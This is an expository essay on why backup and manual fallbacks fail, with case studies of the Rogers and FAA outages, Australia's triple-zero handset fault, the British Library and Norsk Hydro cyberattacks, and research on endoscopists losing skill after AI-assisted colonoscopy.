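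Rogers had held emergency drills before July 2022, and its business continuity team trained every year. Xona Partners found that these drills had not revealed the shortage of independent phones or the operations centre's lack of a backup link. After the outage, Rogers ran several tabletop exercises, in which staff talk through an imagined emergency, and Xona recommended going further. Tabletop exercises can easily miss a communications failure, because people around a table can hear each other whether or not their phones would work.

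Rogers lacked these alternatives, but Xona Partners' published findings do not show that it had cancelled a second carrier's service at the operations centre or reduced its stock of outside SIM cards. The outage is therefore good evidence of what happens when recovery tools depend on the failed system, but it is not evidence that a series of approved changes had removed the alternatives. The documented sequence of steps is the one that lowered the risk rating.

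### What Rogers changed

Rogers has since set overload limits on its core and distribution routers, which deals with the direct cause of the crash. It built a separate management network with its own equipment and bought connections from other carriers for the operations centre and other critical sites. Everyone on its incident and crisis teams now has a SIM card from another company.

Rogers also replaced its risk algorithm. According to Xona Partners, the new one would have rated the deletion of the filter High, because it puts that type of change in a restricted class with stricter audits and approvals. Under the new system, a laboratory test can lower a change's rating, which is a much better reason for lowering it than the success of an earlier phase. The consultants still warned that the algorithm is complicated and that how well it works will only become clear with use. They had reason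 to be cautious, because after an outage in April 2021 Rogers had improved its procedures and strengthened its mobile network, but had not fully extended those improvements to the core.

The most expensive measure is a second core, so that mobile and fixed services no longer share one. Rogers put the cost at $261 million and had not finished the work when Xona Partners reported. A second core would limit a similar crash to either mobile or fixed services, unless Rogers made the same faulty change to both cores at once. Rogers was also considering whether each core could back up the other, but had no timetable.

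Rogers and eleven other companies agreed to carry each other's emergency calls in a major outage. The consultants considered this a good first step, but advised testing it under the conditions of the 2022 outage, when the radio masts were working but the core was down. They judged Rogers's measures satisfactory overall. Their assurance about overload protection was conditional on the limits remaining in place, and a later clean-up could remove those too.

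### A router in Arkansas stops flights across the United States

The longest nationwide halt to US flights since September 2001 also began during a step-by-step upgrade. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which runs American air traffic control, relies on a telecommunications network that a contractor, L3Harris, owns and operates. L3Harris has been replacing the network's copper lines with fibre one site at a time, and installing routers that let older equipment exchange data with newer equipment. On the afternoon of Friday 13 November 2026, a technician was installing one of these routers at a remote radio site in El Dorado, Arkansas.

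MeriTalk's *FAA Investigates Cause of Nationwide Ground Stop* reports, from the FAA's first account, that the network began receiving about 1,000 connection attempts every four to five seconds and older equipment became unstable. Radar and radio signals became unreliable at 17 of the 22 regional centres that direct high-altitude traffic. The FAA ordered a ground stop, which barred aircraft from taking off, and did not let air traffic resume until 8:15 p.m. Eastern, nearly five hours after the trouble began. L3Harris stabilised the network by blocking El Dorado and a radar site in Amarillo, Texas, which had also been sending excess network traffic.

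The technician was working on a busy Friday afternoon because the FAA does maintenance at major facilities at night but allows daytime work at remote sites, which it considered unimportant to the rest of the network. In CBS News' *Ground stop proves "we have to get off old network"*, the transportation secretary, Sean Duffy, said that the risk had historically been very low and that L3Harris had done this work thousands of times. As at Rogers, a good record had justified a lighter precaution. The FAA was comparing sites rather than phases of one project, though, and thousands of repetitions are much better evidence than Rogers' five.

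Past successes are good evidence only about what those upgrades had in common. WPXI's *Routers’ ‘incompatibility’ was cause of nationwide ground stop, FAA contractor says* (2026) reports that L3Harris had upgraded thousands of sites over the years, but that only 68 other routers of the model it installed at El Dorado were already in operation. Sixty-eight successes are consistent with a failure rate of up to about 4 per cent. If one installation in a thousand could set off a flood, the FAA should have expected three or four floods over the full programme of more than 3,600 routers.

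The successes may not have been independent either. L3Harris had replaced the equipment at Amarillo about three weeks earlier, and a count on 12 November would probably have included it as a success. Then the work at El Dorado appeared to cause trouble at Amarillo. If the new routers can disturb each other, each installation adds a possible source of trouble, so the sixty-ninth carries a different risk from the first. Investigators had not established this by early December, but scoring each site separately would not reveal it.

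The FAA's administrator, Bryan Bedford, told a House subcommittee on 1 December that a technician had tried to install the router at El Dorado on 21 October and failed. According to his testimony, quoted in FedScoop's *Improper configuration, installation led to FAA nationwide ground stop, administrator says*, the technician had great difficulty again on 13 November because an undetected fault in the primary fibre line kept the router from configuring itself properly. The technician "ultimately forced it through", which flooded a backup copper line with signals. The October failure was a warning that should have counted for more than thousands of successes elsewhere, because it was the only direct evidence about this site's line.

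### Three explanations for the same flood

FAA administrator Bryan Bedford blamed a bad installation on a defective line, but also acknowledged a weakness in the network's design. L3Harris blamed an incompatibility between two types of router, made worse by a recent change from copper to fibre, and said it had asked the manufacturer for a software change. Hewlett Packard Enterprise, which makes the Juniper routers involved, said the device had worked exactly as the installer configured it, according to HeadTopics' *FAA Administrator Bryan Bedford Faces Lawmakers Over Historic Ground Stop*. The company also said on 1 December that it had received no request to change its software, according to Travel Noire's *FAA Reveals How A Technology Failure In Arkansas Grounded Flights Nationwide*.

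Duffy's account has changed. Two days after the ground stop, the secretary said the work had been done "appropriately". On 2 December Duffy told a Senate subcommittee that L3Harris had misconfigured the router and created a loop of data, and called this the vendor's error. KSL's *Duffy says better oversight of contractors needed* notes that this differs somewhat from Bedford's emphasis on the flawed line. Each party also has an interest in the answer, since L3Harris and the router maker could face blame and the administration is asking Congress for $50 billion to modernise the system.

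The explanations could all be true. A damaged line could have prevented normal configuration, a forced configuration could have started the loop, and an incompatibility could have let the loop spread. But they suggest different remedies. If the main problem was forcing the installation, requiring technicians to stop after a failed attempt would help. If it was an incompatibility, the same danger may exist wherever the two types of router are connected, however careful the installer is. Under any of these explanations, equipment at one remote site could send out more traffic than older equipment elsewhere could handle, and Rogers's core routers had the same weakness.

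### What still worked, and what investigators do not yet know

Nearly 3,500 aircraft were in the air when the FAA ordered the ground stop, and controllers brought them down safely. Military Aerospace's *FAA investigates network failure that grounded flights nationwide* reports that some radio frequencies and radar feeds worked throughout, and that urgent medical, military and police flights continued. Duffy said that controllers and pilots had procedures for unreliable signals and had trained for them. Stopping departures was part of the fallback, because it left the remaining equipment with fewer aircraft to handle every minute. The fallback could not keep the airlines running. They cancelled about 12,500 flights that day, although the ground stop did not cause all of the cancellations.

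WHDH's *FAA leader says ground stop caused by bad installation of new router* reports that controllers had intermittent signals on both primary and backup lines, and Bedford said that a backup line had carried the flood. CBS News' *Outdated infrastructure is to blame for hours long ground stop* reports that the FAA had earlier said L3Harris had not made sure that the system's redundancies worked, after failures at a telephone company halted flights at Dallas's two main airports for about five hours in September 2025.

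Diagnosis also took time in this case. Duffy said that the ground stop could have ended sooner if L3Harris had located the problem faster, according to Newsday's *DOT's Duffy said ground stop might have been shorter* (2026). He later told senators that the technicians at El Dorado were not adequately equipped to monitor the network for trouble. Nobody has reported that the technicians lost access to their repair tools the way Rogers's engineers did.

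The FAA's analysis of the cause was still preliminary in early December. On 2 December Duffy asked the Transportation Department's inspector general to investigate how L3Harris managed the network and audit the FAA's supervision of it, according to MeriTalk's *Duffy Seeks Probe of FAA Contractor After Nationwide Ground Stop*. L3Harris's network logs from 13 November could establish the cause, but access to them is in dispute. Duffy told senators that the company had not handed them over, while L3Harris said that FAA officials had been reading them at its headquarters since 14 November.

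As a precaution, the FAA has turned off the broadcasting function on more than 60 similar routers and suspended further installations. But it cannot keep the old lines indefinitely. The copper connection at El Dorado had become unusable, and Duffy said the telephone company had forced the FAA to replace it.

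## Old equipment counted on in an emergency: Australian mobile phones and the British Library

A company that retires an old network may also disable equipment that belongs to other people. By the end of October 2024, Australia's three mobile carriers, Telstra, Optus and TPG Telecom (which runs the Vodafone network), had closed their 3G networks. A year later, Telstra found that 71 older Samsung phone models could fail to reach the emergency number, 000, when only the Vodafone network was available. A setting in the phones' software restricted emergency calls on that network to 3G, which Vodafone no longer had.

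### How an emergency call moves to a rival's network

When someone dials 000, the phone tries its usual network first. If that fails, it looks for another network in range and uses that instead, which engineers call emergency camp-on. The other carrier passes the call to Telstra, whose operators answer every 000 call and transfer the caller to the police, fire or ambulance service. The phone has to start the switch between networks itself, according to the legal definition in *Proposed amendments to the Telecommunications (Emergency Call Service) Determination 2019* (2026), by the Australian Communications and Media Authority (ACMA), which regulates the carriers.

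CyberShack's *What happens when you call 000* reports that camp-on works without credit or even a SIM card. But the caller may wait in silence for up to 60 seconds, and the wait reached 90 seconds during a Telstra outage in July 2026. The operator also does not receive the location that a phone normally sends automatically. Phone owners cannot practise using camp-on, because non-emergency calls to 000 are an offence.

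Camp-on works only if another network is in range and working, and the phone leaves its own network when that network cannot carry the call. In the Rogers outage, many phones stayed on the Rogers network because its masts kept transmitting. The phone's settings must also suit the network it moves to, and the Samsung phones' settings did not.

Voice calls work in much the same way on every company's 3G network. A 4G network carries voice as data, using a method called VoLTE (Voice over LTE), and the phone needs a stored profile of settings to use it. Hackaday's *Why Samsung Phones Are Failing Emergency Calls In Australia* (2025) explains that a profile that works on the owner's usual network may be incompatible with a rival's. Owners could also make ordinary calls every day without learning that their phone couldn't call 000 over 4G. The Department of Infrastructure's guide *Australia's 3G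 networks have now been switched off* lists phones that had VoLTE but still needed 3G for emergency calls.

### What the closures changed

The carriers closed 3G for a commercial reason, to reuse its radio frequencies for 4G and 5G. The government first asked them for assurances that 4G coverage would be at least as good, that emergency calls would remain reliable and that affected customers would get notice and help, according to the Department of Infrastructure's *Triple Zero Custodian supplementary submission to the Environment and Communications References Committee* (2026). Optus had already told the department in June 2023 that some phones would be unable to call 000, according to the Parliament of Australia's *Interim Report* on the closures.

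TPG closed its 3G network first, when phones that needed 3G could still use a rival's. Telstra and Optus closed theirs on 28 October 2024, which left no 3G network to fall back on, much as closing the second of the utility's two logins removed all access. New rules that took effect the same day required carriers to identify phones that could not call 000, even by camping on to another carrier's network, tell their owners and stop serving those phones (ACMA, *New telco rules to support continued access to Triple Zero*, 2024). Carriers almost immediately blocked about 276,000 of the more than 30 million phones in use.

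Those phones could not have called 000 at all. The Samsung fault was harder to detect because the affected phones could still make emergency calls on Telstra's and Optus's 4G networks. TPG discovered part of the fault in 2024, when it found older Samsung phones that could not call 000 on Vodafone's 4G network and could not be fixed with an update. It blocked them from its own network, but some of the same models kept working for customers of other carriers.

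TPG explained in Vodafone Australia's *Triple Zero and Samsung Devices* (2025) that the phones were permanently set to use only 3G for emergency calls through Vodafone's network, even with another carrier's SIM card, a restriction TPG had not known about. A Telstra customer with no signal from Telstra or Optus could therefore be unable to call an ambulance, even beside a working Vodafone mast.

Nobody has fully explained why the phones had this setting. Telstra said that was a question for Samsung and Vodafone. Industry sources quoted in iTnews' *Samsung triple zero firmware issue set to grow as inquiry nears* called it "highly irregular" and said TPG had not asked for it. ChannelNews' *Telstra And TPG Chiefs Called To Senate As Triple Zero Concerns Grow* reports that Samsung told a Senate inquiry that the problem arose from network conditions when it introduced the phones and from the later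 closures, and that handset makers had met the standards. Samsung's partial explanation is plausible, since a phone restricted to 3G for emergency calls would have worked while Vodafone had a 3G network.

### One failed call and a list of 71 models

On 24 September 2025, someone at Wentworth Falls, in the Blue Mountains west of Sydney, could not get through to 000 on a TPG customer's Samsung phone. TPG and Telstra found no network outage. The department asked TPG for details and warned ACMA that the case might point to a wider fault in handsets. The investigations that followed led Telstra to the locked setting, which it reported to the government on 20 October. Standard tests cannot reliably detect the fault, according to iTnews's sources, and Telstra found it only with more advanced methods.

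By January 2026 the list had grown to 72 Samsung models. Software updates could fix 60 of them, and carriers had to block the other 12, according to iTnews' *ACMA tries to source unfixable Samsung handsets*. Telstra had also added Oppo A53 phones running early software.

Counts of individual phones vary much more. In December 2025, Samsung told the Senate inquiry that about 1.6 million phones had received the update and that 98,000 still in use had not. iTnews' *Samsung* splits these into 60,000 on Telstra's network, 28,000 on Optus's and 10,000 on TPG's. An update could fix all 98,000, but the carriers estimated that another 49,000 phones were beyond repair. SBS News' *Thousands of Samsung phones may still be unable to call triple-zero* reports that Optus had earlier given a worst case of 470,000 on its network alone, a figure that included phones nobody was using.

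For a Telstra or Optus customer, the added danger was small. If each of the three networks is unavailable to a caller 1 per cent of the time, independently of the others, all three are unavailable together one time in a million. A phone that cannot use Vodafone's network fails whenever Telstra and Optus are both unavailable, which is one time in 10,000. That is a hundred times as often, but still rare. The real difference is probably smaller, because a caller in a remote valley may well be out of range of every carrier. Vodafone customers were in much more danger, because the setting could stop their calls to 000 even when their own network was working normally.

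### The deaths

TPG has reported two deaths, both involving phones on its own network. According to SBS News' *TPG reveals second possible fatality linked to triple-zero failure*, TPG's chief executive, Iñaki Berroeta, told the Senate that the customer in the Wentworth Falls case got help about five minutes after the failed call by ringing the National Relay Service, which assists people with hearing or speech difficulties. He believed the customer had later died. But the Department of Infrastructure said it could not establish who had made the 000 calls, or whether they came before or after the death. It is therefore unclear whether the failed call led to a death.

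On 13 November, a customer of Lebara, a TPG brand, died in Sydney after calls to 000 failed. TPG blamed outdated software on the customer's Samsung phone, according to SBS News' *Person dies after triple-zero call failure, TPG confirms, sparking investigation*. TPG had sent its latest warning to owners of affected phones on 7 November. ACMA opened investigations into both cases.

Both cases are evidence of what the setting could do to Vodafone's own customers. Neither involved a network outage, so they don't show camp-on failing after a carrier's network went down. The Optus outage of 18 September 2025 was a separate event that began with a firewall upgrade. More than 450 emergency calls failed during that outage, according to Information Age's *Optus faces $250m Triple Zero lawsuit* (2026).

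An update would have let the Wentworth Falls phone call 000 over Vodafone's 4G network. *Australia's 000 failures* (Parker, 2026), an opinion article critical of the closures, identifies the phone as a Galaxy J2 Pro from 2018. Only the version sold for Vodafone's prepaid service needed the update. Carriers were blocking phones by make and model, so TPG could either cut off every J2 Pro, including those that worked, or leave the dangerous ones connected. It left them connected and sent reminders. In May 2025 TPG told ACMA that blocking individual phones would take too many resources to be practical, but it began doing so after the September call.

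Reminders work only if the owner acts on them, and owners had little reason to suspect a phone that made ordinary calls every day. Berroeta told senators that the Wentworth Falls customer had received warnings for several months, according to Information Age's *Govt left unaware of second Samsung Triple Zero death*.

### Who could see the whole

Samsung knew what was in the phones' software, but the carriers decided when to close their networks. TPG found that certain phones failed on Vodafone and blocked those phones to protect its own customers. Telstra's and Optus's customers had phones that could call 000 on their own carrier's network. Each carrier could reasonably answer whether its closure was safe for its own customers. But camp-on depended on how a phone sold for one network would behave on another after all the closures, and no carrier could work that out from its own records.

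The rules required carriers to check whether a new customer's phone could reach 000 both on their own network and through camp-on (ACMA, 2024). But a carrier cannot easily check camp-on by itself, because it has to cut a phone off from two networks and then place an emergency call on a competitor's. The carriers had only recently begun to build a shared database of faulty phones when TPG reported the November death, according to iTnews' *TPG Telecom reports triple zero death linked to Samsung handset*. They said they had repeatedly asked ACMA to publish its register of compliant handsets, and that ACMA had refused.

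The failed calls also left little evidence. Parker argues that a carrier has no record of a 000 call from an incompatible 4G phone, because the phone never makes a connection that the carrier could log. To the carrier's engineers, the phone looks the same as one that is out of range. If Parker is right, they could have monitored their equipment closely without learning that anyone had dialled 000. They found out about the failed calls because a case reached the authorities.

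Australia has since made one office responsible for the whole emergency call system. The Triple Zero Custodian, part of the Department of Infrastructure, began work in March 2025 and gained legal powers on 31 October. It can demand information from the carriers, and its questions about the failed call at Wentworth Falls helped uncover a fault in more than a million phones. That is a good argument for having such an office, although in this case it acted only after the fallback had failed someone.

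### New rules and tests

ACMA's new outage rules took effect on 1 November 2025. Its *Access emergency call service during network outages FAQs industry* explains that a carrier must switch off a mobile base station that has lost all connection to the core network and cannot carry emergency calls. Phones then search for another network. Existing rules also require carriers to share information and prepare management plans before making network changes that will affect emergency calls. These plans let rival carriers object before a change, but they can cover only the effects somebody has thought of.

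Testing can find the others. A code that ACMA (2025) registered in October requires carriers to supply equipment to a laboratory at the University of Technology Sydney, which tests a range of phones on all three networks. The first round began on 5 November 2025, and the Department of Infrastructure's *Triple Zero Custodian—Progress Report* (2026) says there will be two rounds a year. This is a state check, which inspects whether the fallback conditions hold now, regardless of any changes made. The oldest equipment can be hard to obtain. In January 2026 ACMA advertised for some of the unfixable Samsung phones that carriers were telling customers to replace, and iTnews found few for sale on eBay, mostly untested or broken.

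A new standard for phones supplied in Australia took effect on 4 December 2026, with a 12-month transition for existing models. The industry's test method checks calls to 000 and 112, another emergency number, on all three networks, with and without an active SIM, according to Bez Kabli's *Australia tightens emergency-call standards for new mobile phones* (2026). This should stop importers from bringing in phones that cannot use today's networks, but it offers less protection against later network changes. For example, a Galaxy J2 Pro might well have passed such a test in 2018, when Vodafone still had a 3G network, but its software stayed the same while the network changed.

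ACMA has also revised the blocking rules, which critics had considered too crude. From February 2027, carriers must check whether they can fix an affected phone before blocking it, and must share information about affected phones with each other. Telecompaper's *ACMA revises rules for blocking phones unable to access triple zero* links the revision to evidence that some phones could be repaired and that others had failed only because of temporary network problems. The earlier rules had treated very different dangers alike. Blocking was easy to justify for a Vodafone customer whose phone could not call 000 on Vodafone's network. But a Telstra customer with an unfixable phone lost a working telephone to prevent a failure that might arise once in thousands of emergencies. Carriers offered discounted replacements, but anyone who did not get one was worse off.

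### The British Library's old systems

The British Library, the national library of the United Kingdom, also had old equipment to bring back after a ransomware attack in October 2023. Criminals broke into its network, stole data, encrypted systems and demanded payment. The Library published its account of the attack, *Learning lessons from the cyber-attack*, in March 2024.

The British Library's email, finance and payroll ran on outside cloud services and kept working. Its library management software was among many legacy systems that staff found extremely difficult to restore. A blog post from LSE (2024) suggests that managers had funded general office functions and neglected specialist ones, though the Library may just have found it easier to buy modern payroll software than to replace specialist systems built up over decades.

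According to the review, quoted in Professional Security Magazine, the Library could neither buy again nor restore some of its old software because suppliers no longer supported it, and other programs would not run on modern servers or with modern security controls. UKAuthority's *British Library shares lessons from cyber attack* reports that the Library could restore a further group only after modifying the programs or moving to newer versions.

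The Library had secure copies of its digital collections but lacked suitable systems on which to restore them. A restore test like those GitLab now runs might not have revealed this, because a copy restored to the old servers the week before the attack might have worked. To test recovery from an attack, staff would have had to restore a copy to a new, properly secured machine.

The old systems also made the attack worse. Their complexity gave the intruders wider access than a modern network would have allowed. Some ageing applications could not pass data to each other, so staff had routinely moved it by hand. This left several copies of customers' and employees' details on the network, which added to what the thieves could take.

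The Library put a searchable version of its main catalogue back online in January 2024, but readers could not order through it as before, so staff handled requests with slower, partly manual procedures. Items in the automated vaults at Boston Spa, in Yorkshire, were still unavailable when Professional Security Magazine covered the review, since taking a request on paper does not help if only a machine can fetch the book.

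Databarracks' *Anatomy of a Crisis* (2026), published two and a half years after the attack, describes a recovery programme lasting several years because the Library had to rebuild or replace systems it could not restore. Databarracks, which sells recovery services and so has an interest in the subject, puts the cost at more than ten times the original ransom demand. But paying the ransom would not have modernised the old systems, and much of the rebuilding was work the Library had put off. The attack forced it to do that work while services were down.

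### Paying to keep an old system usable

The Library's review recommends spending more on technology throughout its life. That looks obviously right after an attack, and it can look just as obvious after a phone company's outage. Information Age reports that Telstra's July 2026 outage may have started with a 20-year-old server, worth about $30,000, that the company had not replaced. Telstra faced a possible fine of up to $30 million. Replacing the server would have paid for itself if it had cut the chance of that fine by even a tenth of a percentage point.

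Before the outage, though, Telstra may not have known which server would fail. Replacing 2,000 old servers at the same price would cost a company $60 million, twice the maximum fine. It has to decide which ones matter, so it needs to know what depends on each. Keeping the 3G networks open would also have protected the Samsung phones, and Parker considers the closures premature. But the carriers would have had to keep maintaining the networks and using frequencies for 3G that could carry far more traffic on 4G and 5G.

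Leaving an old system unpatched may cause no trouble at first, but the organisation may later find the system too risky to use. Some of the British Library's old software would not run with modern security controls. To use it again, staff would have had to weaken those controls on a network that criminals had just broken into. The electricity utility could face the same choice if its paper dispatch routine relied on an address database on an unpatched server. If an intruder disabled the dispatch software, the dispatchers would need the server for addresses, but switching it on would give the intruder an easy target. Printing the addresses every month and shutting the old server down would probably be cheaper and safer.

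## Staff who can still do the work by hand: Norsk Hydro and a colonoscopy study

A printed address list would help the electricity utility only if some of its dispatchers still knew how to work from paper. That skill is harder to inspect than a server or a radio, because a dispatcher who has forgotten the routine looks the same as one who remembers it. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, explained how automation causes this kind of forgetting. She wrote about industrial plants where operators watch an automatic control system and take over when it fails.

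### The work that automation leaves to people

Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the operator with the rest, which usually includes taking over in an emergency. Something is probably wrong with a plant that needs a manual takeover, so its operator should be more skilled and less busy than average. But by then the automatic system has spent months or years doing the routine work that used to give the operator practice.

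An experienced operator moves a process to a new level with few adjustments, and the output settles smoothly, while a beginner makes it swing back and forth around the target. Physical skills fade without use, so someone who once ran the plant well but has only watched it for years may cause the same swings. That operator will also find it hard to tell whether the plant is faulty or the last adjustment was wrong. Knowledge also fades. Bainbridge argued that people learn how a process behaves by acting on it and seeing the result, and that they soon forget most of what they learn in a classroom unless they also do practical exercises.

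In 1983, many of the people who monitored automated plants had earlier run them by hand. Bainbridge reported a concern that the new systems were "riding on their skills", which later generations could not be expected to have. These supervisors' success would therefore be poor evidence about their successors, much as five successful phases at Rogers were poor evidence about the sixth. A company whose supervisors had coped with every breakdown in the fifteen years since automation might still conclude that the job needs no manual training, just as those supervisors were about to retire.

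The most reliable systems may need the most spending on training, because they fail too rarely to give anyone practice. Bainbridge's short paper is mainly an argument and does not measure how fast skills fade. The blog post *AI and the ironies of automation* applies its reasoning beyond factories, to office workers who supervise AI agents and are meant to step in when something goes wrong.

### Norsk Hydro loses its computers

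Norsk Hydro, a Norwegian aluminium company with about 35,000 employees in 40 countries, had to start working without its computers on the morning of 19 March 2019. Ransomware had begun encrypting its files around midnight. BloombergQuint's *How to Survive a Ransomware Attack Without Paying The Ransom* reports that a worker at its operations centre in Hungary noticed two hours later and, following a set procedure, took the whole network offline. Hydro refused to pay the ransom and spent months rebuilding its systems from backups.

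By 26 March, four of Hydro's five business areas were producing normally, according to Hydro (2019). Two of them, which smelt aluminium and roll it into sheets, needed more manual work than usual. The fifth, Extruded Solutions, pushes heated metal through shaped dies to make parts such as window frames. It had run at about 50 per cent on the Thursday and Friday after the attack, according to Harbor Aluminum's *Hydro's extrusion production expected to recover to a 60% rate today* (2019). Three of its four units had since recovered to 70 to 80 per cent, but the unit that makes building systems was almost at a standstill. That unit began producing again the same day, according to Hydro's *Update on cyber attack March 27*.

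Hydro executives explained in the Norwegian Ocean Industry Authority's *Ransomware taught key lessons* that production was not directly connected to the company's IT platform, so most factories could keep working. Norwegian rules required Hydro's hydropower plants to be completely separate from the platform, and they escaped the attack. At many sites, then, staff had to keep the order book and stock list by hand but did not have to take over from the machines' own controls. Hydro's output figures therefore make the attack look like a harder test of manual skill than it was.

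The factories soon ran short of information. Hydro's finance chief, Eivind Kallevik, said the critical issue was finding customers' orders and the recipe for filling each one (BusinessLIVE, 2019). Hydro owned more than 50,000 dies, and workers used software to find out which one to take off the shelf. At Cressona, Pennsylvania, where the damage was worst, according to BloombergQuint, employees asked customers to send their orders again. They printed the orders from old computers that the plant had kept in storage, and salespeople carried the paper to the machines. In other plants, people searched wastepaper baskets for printed customer data.

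Staff at Lichtervelde, in Belgium, hardly noticed the attack. The sales manager there distrusted the IT system and printed all the orders every Monday morning to keep in a ring binder. The attack came early on a Tuesday. Orders go out of date within days, so the binder would have been less useful later in the week. Other information stays current for longer. Staff at the Hamburg site relied on a list of 16,000 spare parts that they had printed months before, according to Hydro's *Employees find creative solutions in response to cyber-attack*.

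### What the pensioners did

Retired workers came back to help, but accounts differ on what they did. BloombergQuint reports that pensioners near the plant at Magnor, in Norway, printed and sorted orders. Microsoft, which helped Hydro recover, published a feature describing retirees who knew the old paper system (Briggs, 2019, *Hackers hit Norsk Hydro with ransomware. The company responded with transparency*). Halvor Molland, Hydro's head of communications, told the Norwegian Ocean Industry Authority that retirees offered their expertise in running machines by hand. Molland said some machines were so thoroughly automated that nobody in the workforce had ever run them manually.

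These accounts probably describe different plants, and Molland would not go as far as the headlines that said pensioners had saved Hydro. The BBC's *How a ransomware attack cost one firm £45m* adds that in many cases production lines had to stop. Even so, the current staff in Molland's remark are a clear example of the later generation that Bainbridge described. They could not run the machines by hand, and Hydro had to depend on former employees who lived nearby and were willing to come in.

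Hydro puts the total cost at around 800 million kroner. Earlier figures are lower, including an estimate of 650 to 750 million in its results for the fourth quarter of 2019. The first full week cost 300 to 350 million, mostly in lost sales at Extruded Solutions. So the fallback worked well for keeping a steady process running, but much less well for filling orders that differed from customer to customer.

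Hydro could not count on the same help today. Someone who retired at 67 in 2014 would now be about 79, and retired workers never had a duty to return. The employees who improvised in 2019 gained experience, but Hydro will lose it when they leave unless they teach it or write it down. The Lichtervelde binder also depended on one person's distrust of computers, and a successor who trusted the system could stop printing without asking anyone.

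Molland said that Hydro had gone too far with automation in some factories and removed "a few too many buttons", and that restoring some manual controls made sense. The company's security chief, Torstein Gimnes Are, recommended keeping useful information on paper. A visitor could find the controls on a machine and check the date on a printout in a few minutes, but would have to ask somebody to run the machine to find out whether anyone could use the controls.

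### Polish endoscopists before and after AI

The Hydro case provides little evidence of how quickly skill fades in people who stay in their jobs. The best-known evidence on this comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor called an endoscopist examines the large bowel with a camera to find and remove adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI software can now analyze the camera's video and mark suspected growths on the screen.

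Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced such software in late 2021. Afterwards, the date of an examination determined whether the software was on or off. The researchers excluded each centre's first 100 examinations after the introduction, to give the doctors time to get used to the software. They compared examinations done without AI in the three months before with those done without it in the three months after. The 19 endoscopists had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had 27.6 years of experience on average.

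Before the software was introduced, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients, or 28.4 per cent. Afterwards, they did so in 145 of 648 patients, or 22.4 per cent. At the earlier rate, they would have found adenomas in about 184 of those 648 patients, 39 more. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the fall runs from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it.

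Something other than the software could still have caused the fall. The observed change is a sum:

observed change = effect of using AI + change in patients + change in workload and routines + chance

To separate these, the researchers would have needed to follow similar doctors without the software over the same months. If the rate had also fallen by four points at centres without AI, for example, AI could explain only two of the six points. The random choice of AI days does not solve this problem, because all the doctors used AI on some days.

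The patients and the workload both changed. Poland suspended its national screening programme on 1 January 2022, which freed the centres to take more people from their waiting lists. The number of examinations in the study rose from 795 to 1,382, including those done with AI. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London suggested that tiredness or a shortage of time could have lowered detection. The later patients were slightly younger, which would lower the rate, but more of them were men, which would raise it. The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for age and sex, but they could not fully adjust for the reason for the examination, which was unknown for 37 per cent of the patients.

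The study's results for examinations *with* AI are another reason for caution. After the software was introduced, doctors using it found adenomas in 25.3 per cent of patients, a lower rate than they had achieved without it a few months earlier. This difference could be chance, but it is also what we would expect if the patients or the workload had changed for everyone. Budzyń and colleagues prefer to compare the 25.3 per cent with the 22.4 per cent found without AI in the same period. They suggest that some of the benefit earlier trials attributed to AI may have reflected a decline in doctors' performance without it.

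*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) adds that neither the number of adenomas found per examination nor the detection of advanced adenomas fell significantly, and argues that this is hard to reconcile with a real loss of skill. This objection is weaker than the one about workload. Adenomas found per examination did fall, from 0.54 to 0.43, and the study may have been too small to distinguish that drop from chance. A less attentive doctor would also probably start missing small growths before large ones.

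Osmani also doubted that doctors with decades of experience could lose a skill in three months, and suggested that their habits might have changed instead. Someone used to waiting for a box on the screen may search less carefully when the software is off. A doctor could probably correct a habit faster than relearn a skill, but for a patient examined on the day the software fails, the result could be much the same.

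van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter with the same title as the study, argued that doctors may be moving their attention to other parts of the examination, such as inspecting the whole bowel surface. In a published reply to this and other letters, Budzyń and two co-authors said that they had designed the study to generate hypotheses, and that rigorous trials should come next.

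### Studies since then

A Norwegian trial published in June 2026 found no loss of skill (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*). The researchers followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 examinations, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. They measured the share of examinations in which the doctor found a polyp, or growth, at least 5 millimetres across. Yuichi Mori had also worked on the Polish study.

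| Endoscopists | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

After adjustment for differences between patients, neither group's final rate differed significantly from its first rate. But the result for experienced doctors is compatible with a fall from 28.3 to about 23 per cent, the lower end of its confidence interval. A large lasting loss is unlikely on this evidence, but a moderate one is possible. Like the Polish study, the trial had no comparison group of doctors who never used the software.

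The two studies also differed in how recently the doctors had used AI. The Norwegian doctors had stopped using it before the final phase, and the experienced ones did their final examinations an average of about four months after their examinations with AI. The Polish doctors were still using it on other days. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss may disappear once the software is gone. Even then, a manual fallback has to work on the day the automated system fails, with staff who were using that system the day before, and the Polish study is closer to that situation.

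A Japanese study by Okumura and colleagues followed doctors at one centre for three years and found no decline in their performance in examinations without AI. The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* calls this reassuring and notes that doctors who were already good at finding adenomas improved further, but acknowledges that the research team included the software's developers. The letter *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026) points out that doctors in the same study found invasive cancer more than twice as often without AI as with it, and suggests that the software distracts them with trivial growths. Differences between the two groups of patients may also explain this result, since the study was observational and a cancer is usually harder to overlook than a small polyp.

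Experiments on ordinary tasks are better controlled but less like professional work. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), people who had AI help on twelve problems solved fewer of the next three without it, and gave up more often, than people who never had help. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) reports that people who asked for AI's help with logic puzzles later solved 3.42 items a minute alone, compared with 3.86 for those who had not asked, though weaker solvers may have been more likely to ask. These participants had only minutes or hours of practice, so the results are more relevant to a new recruit than to an endoscopist with 27 years' experience.

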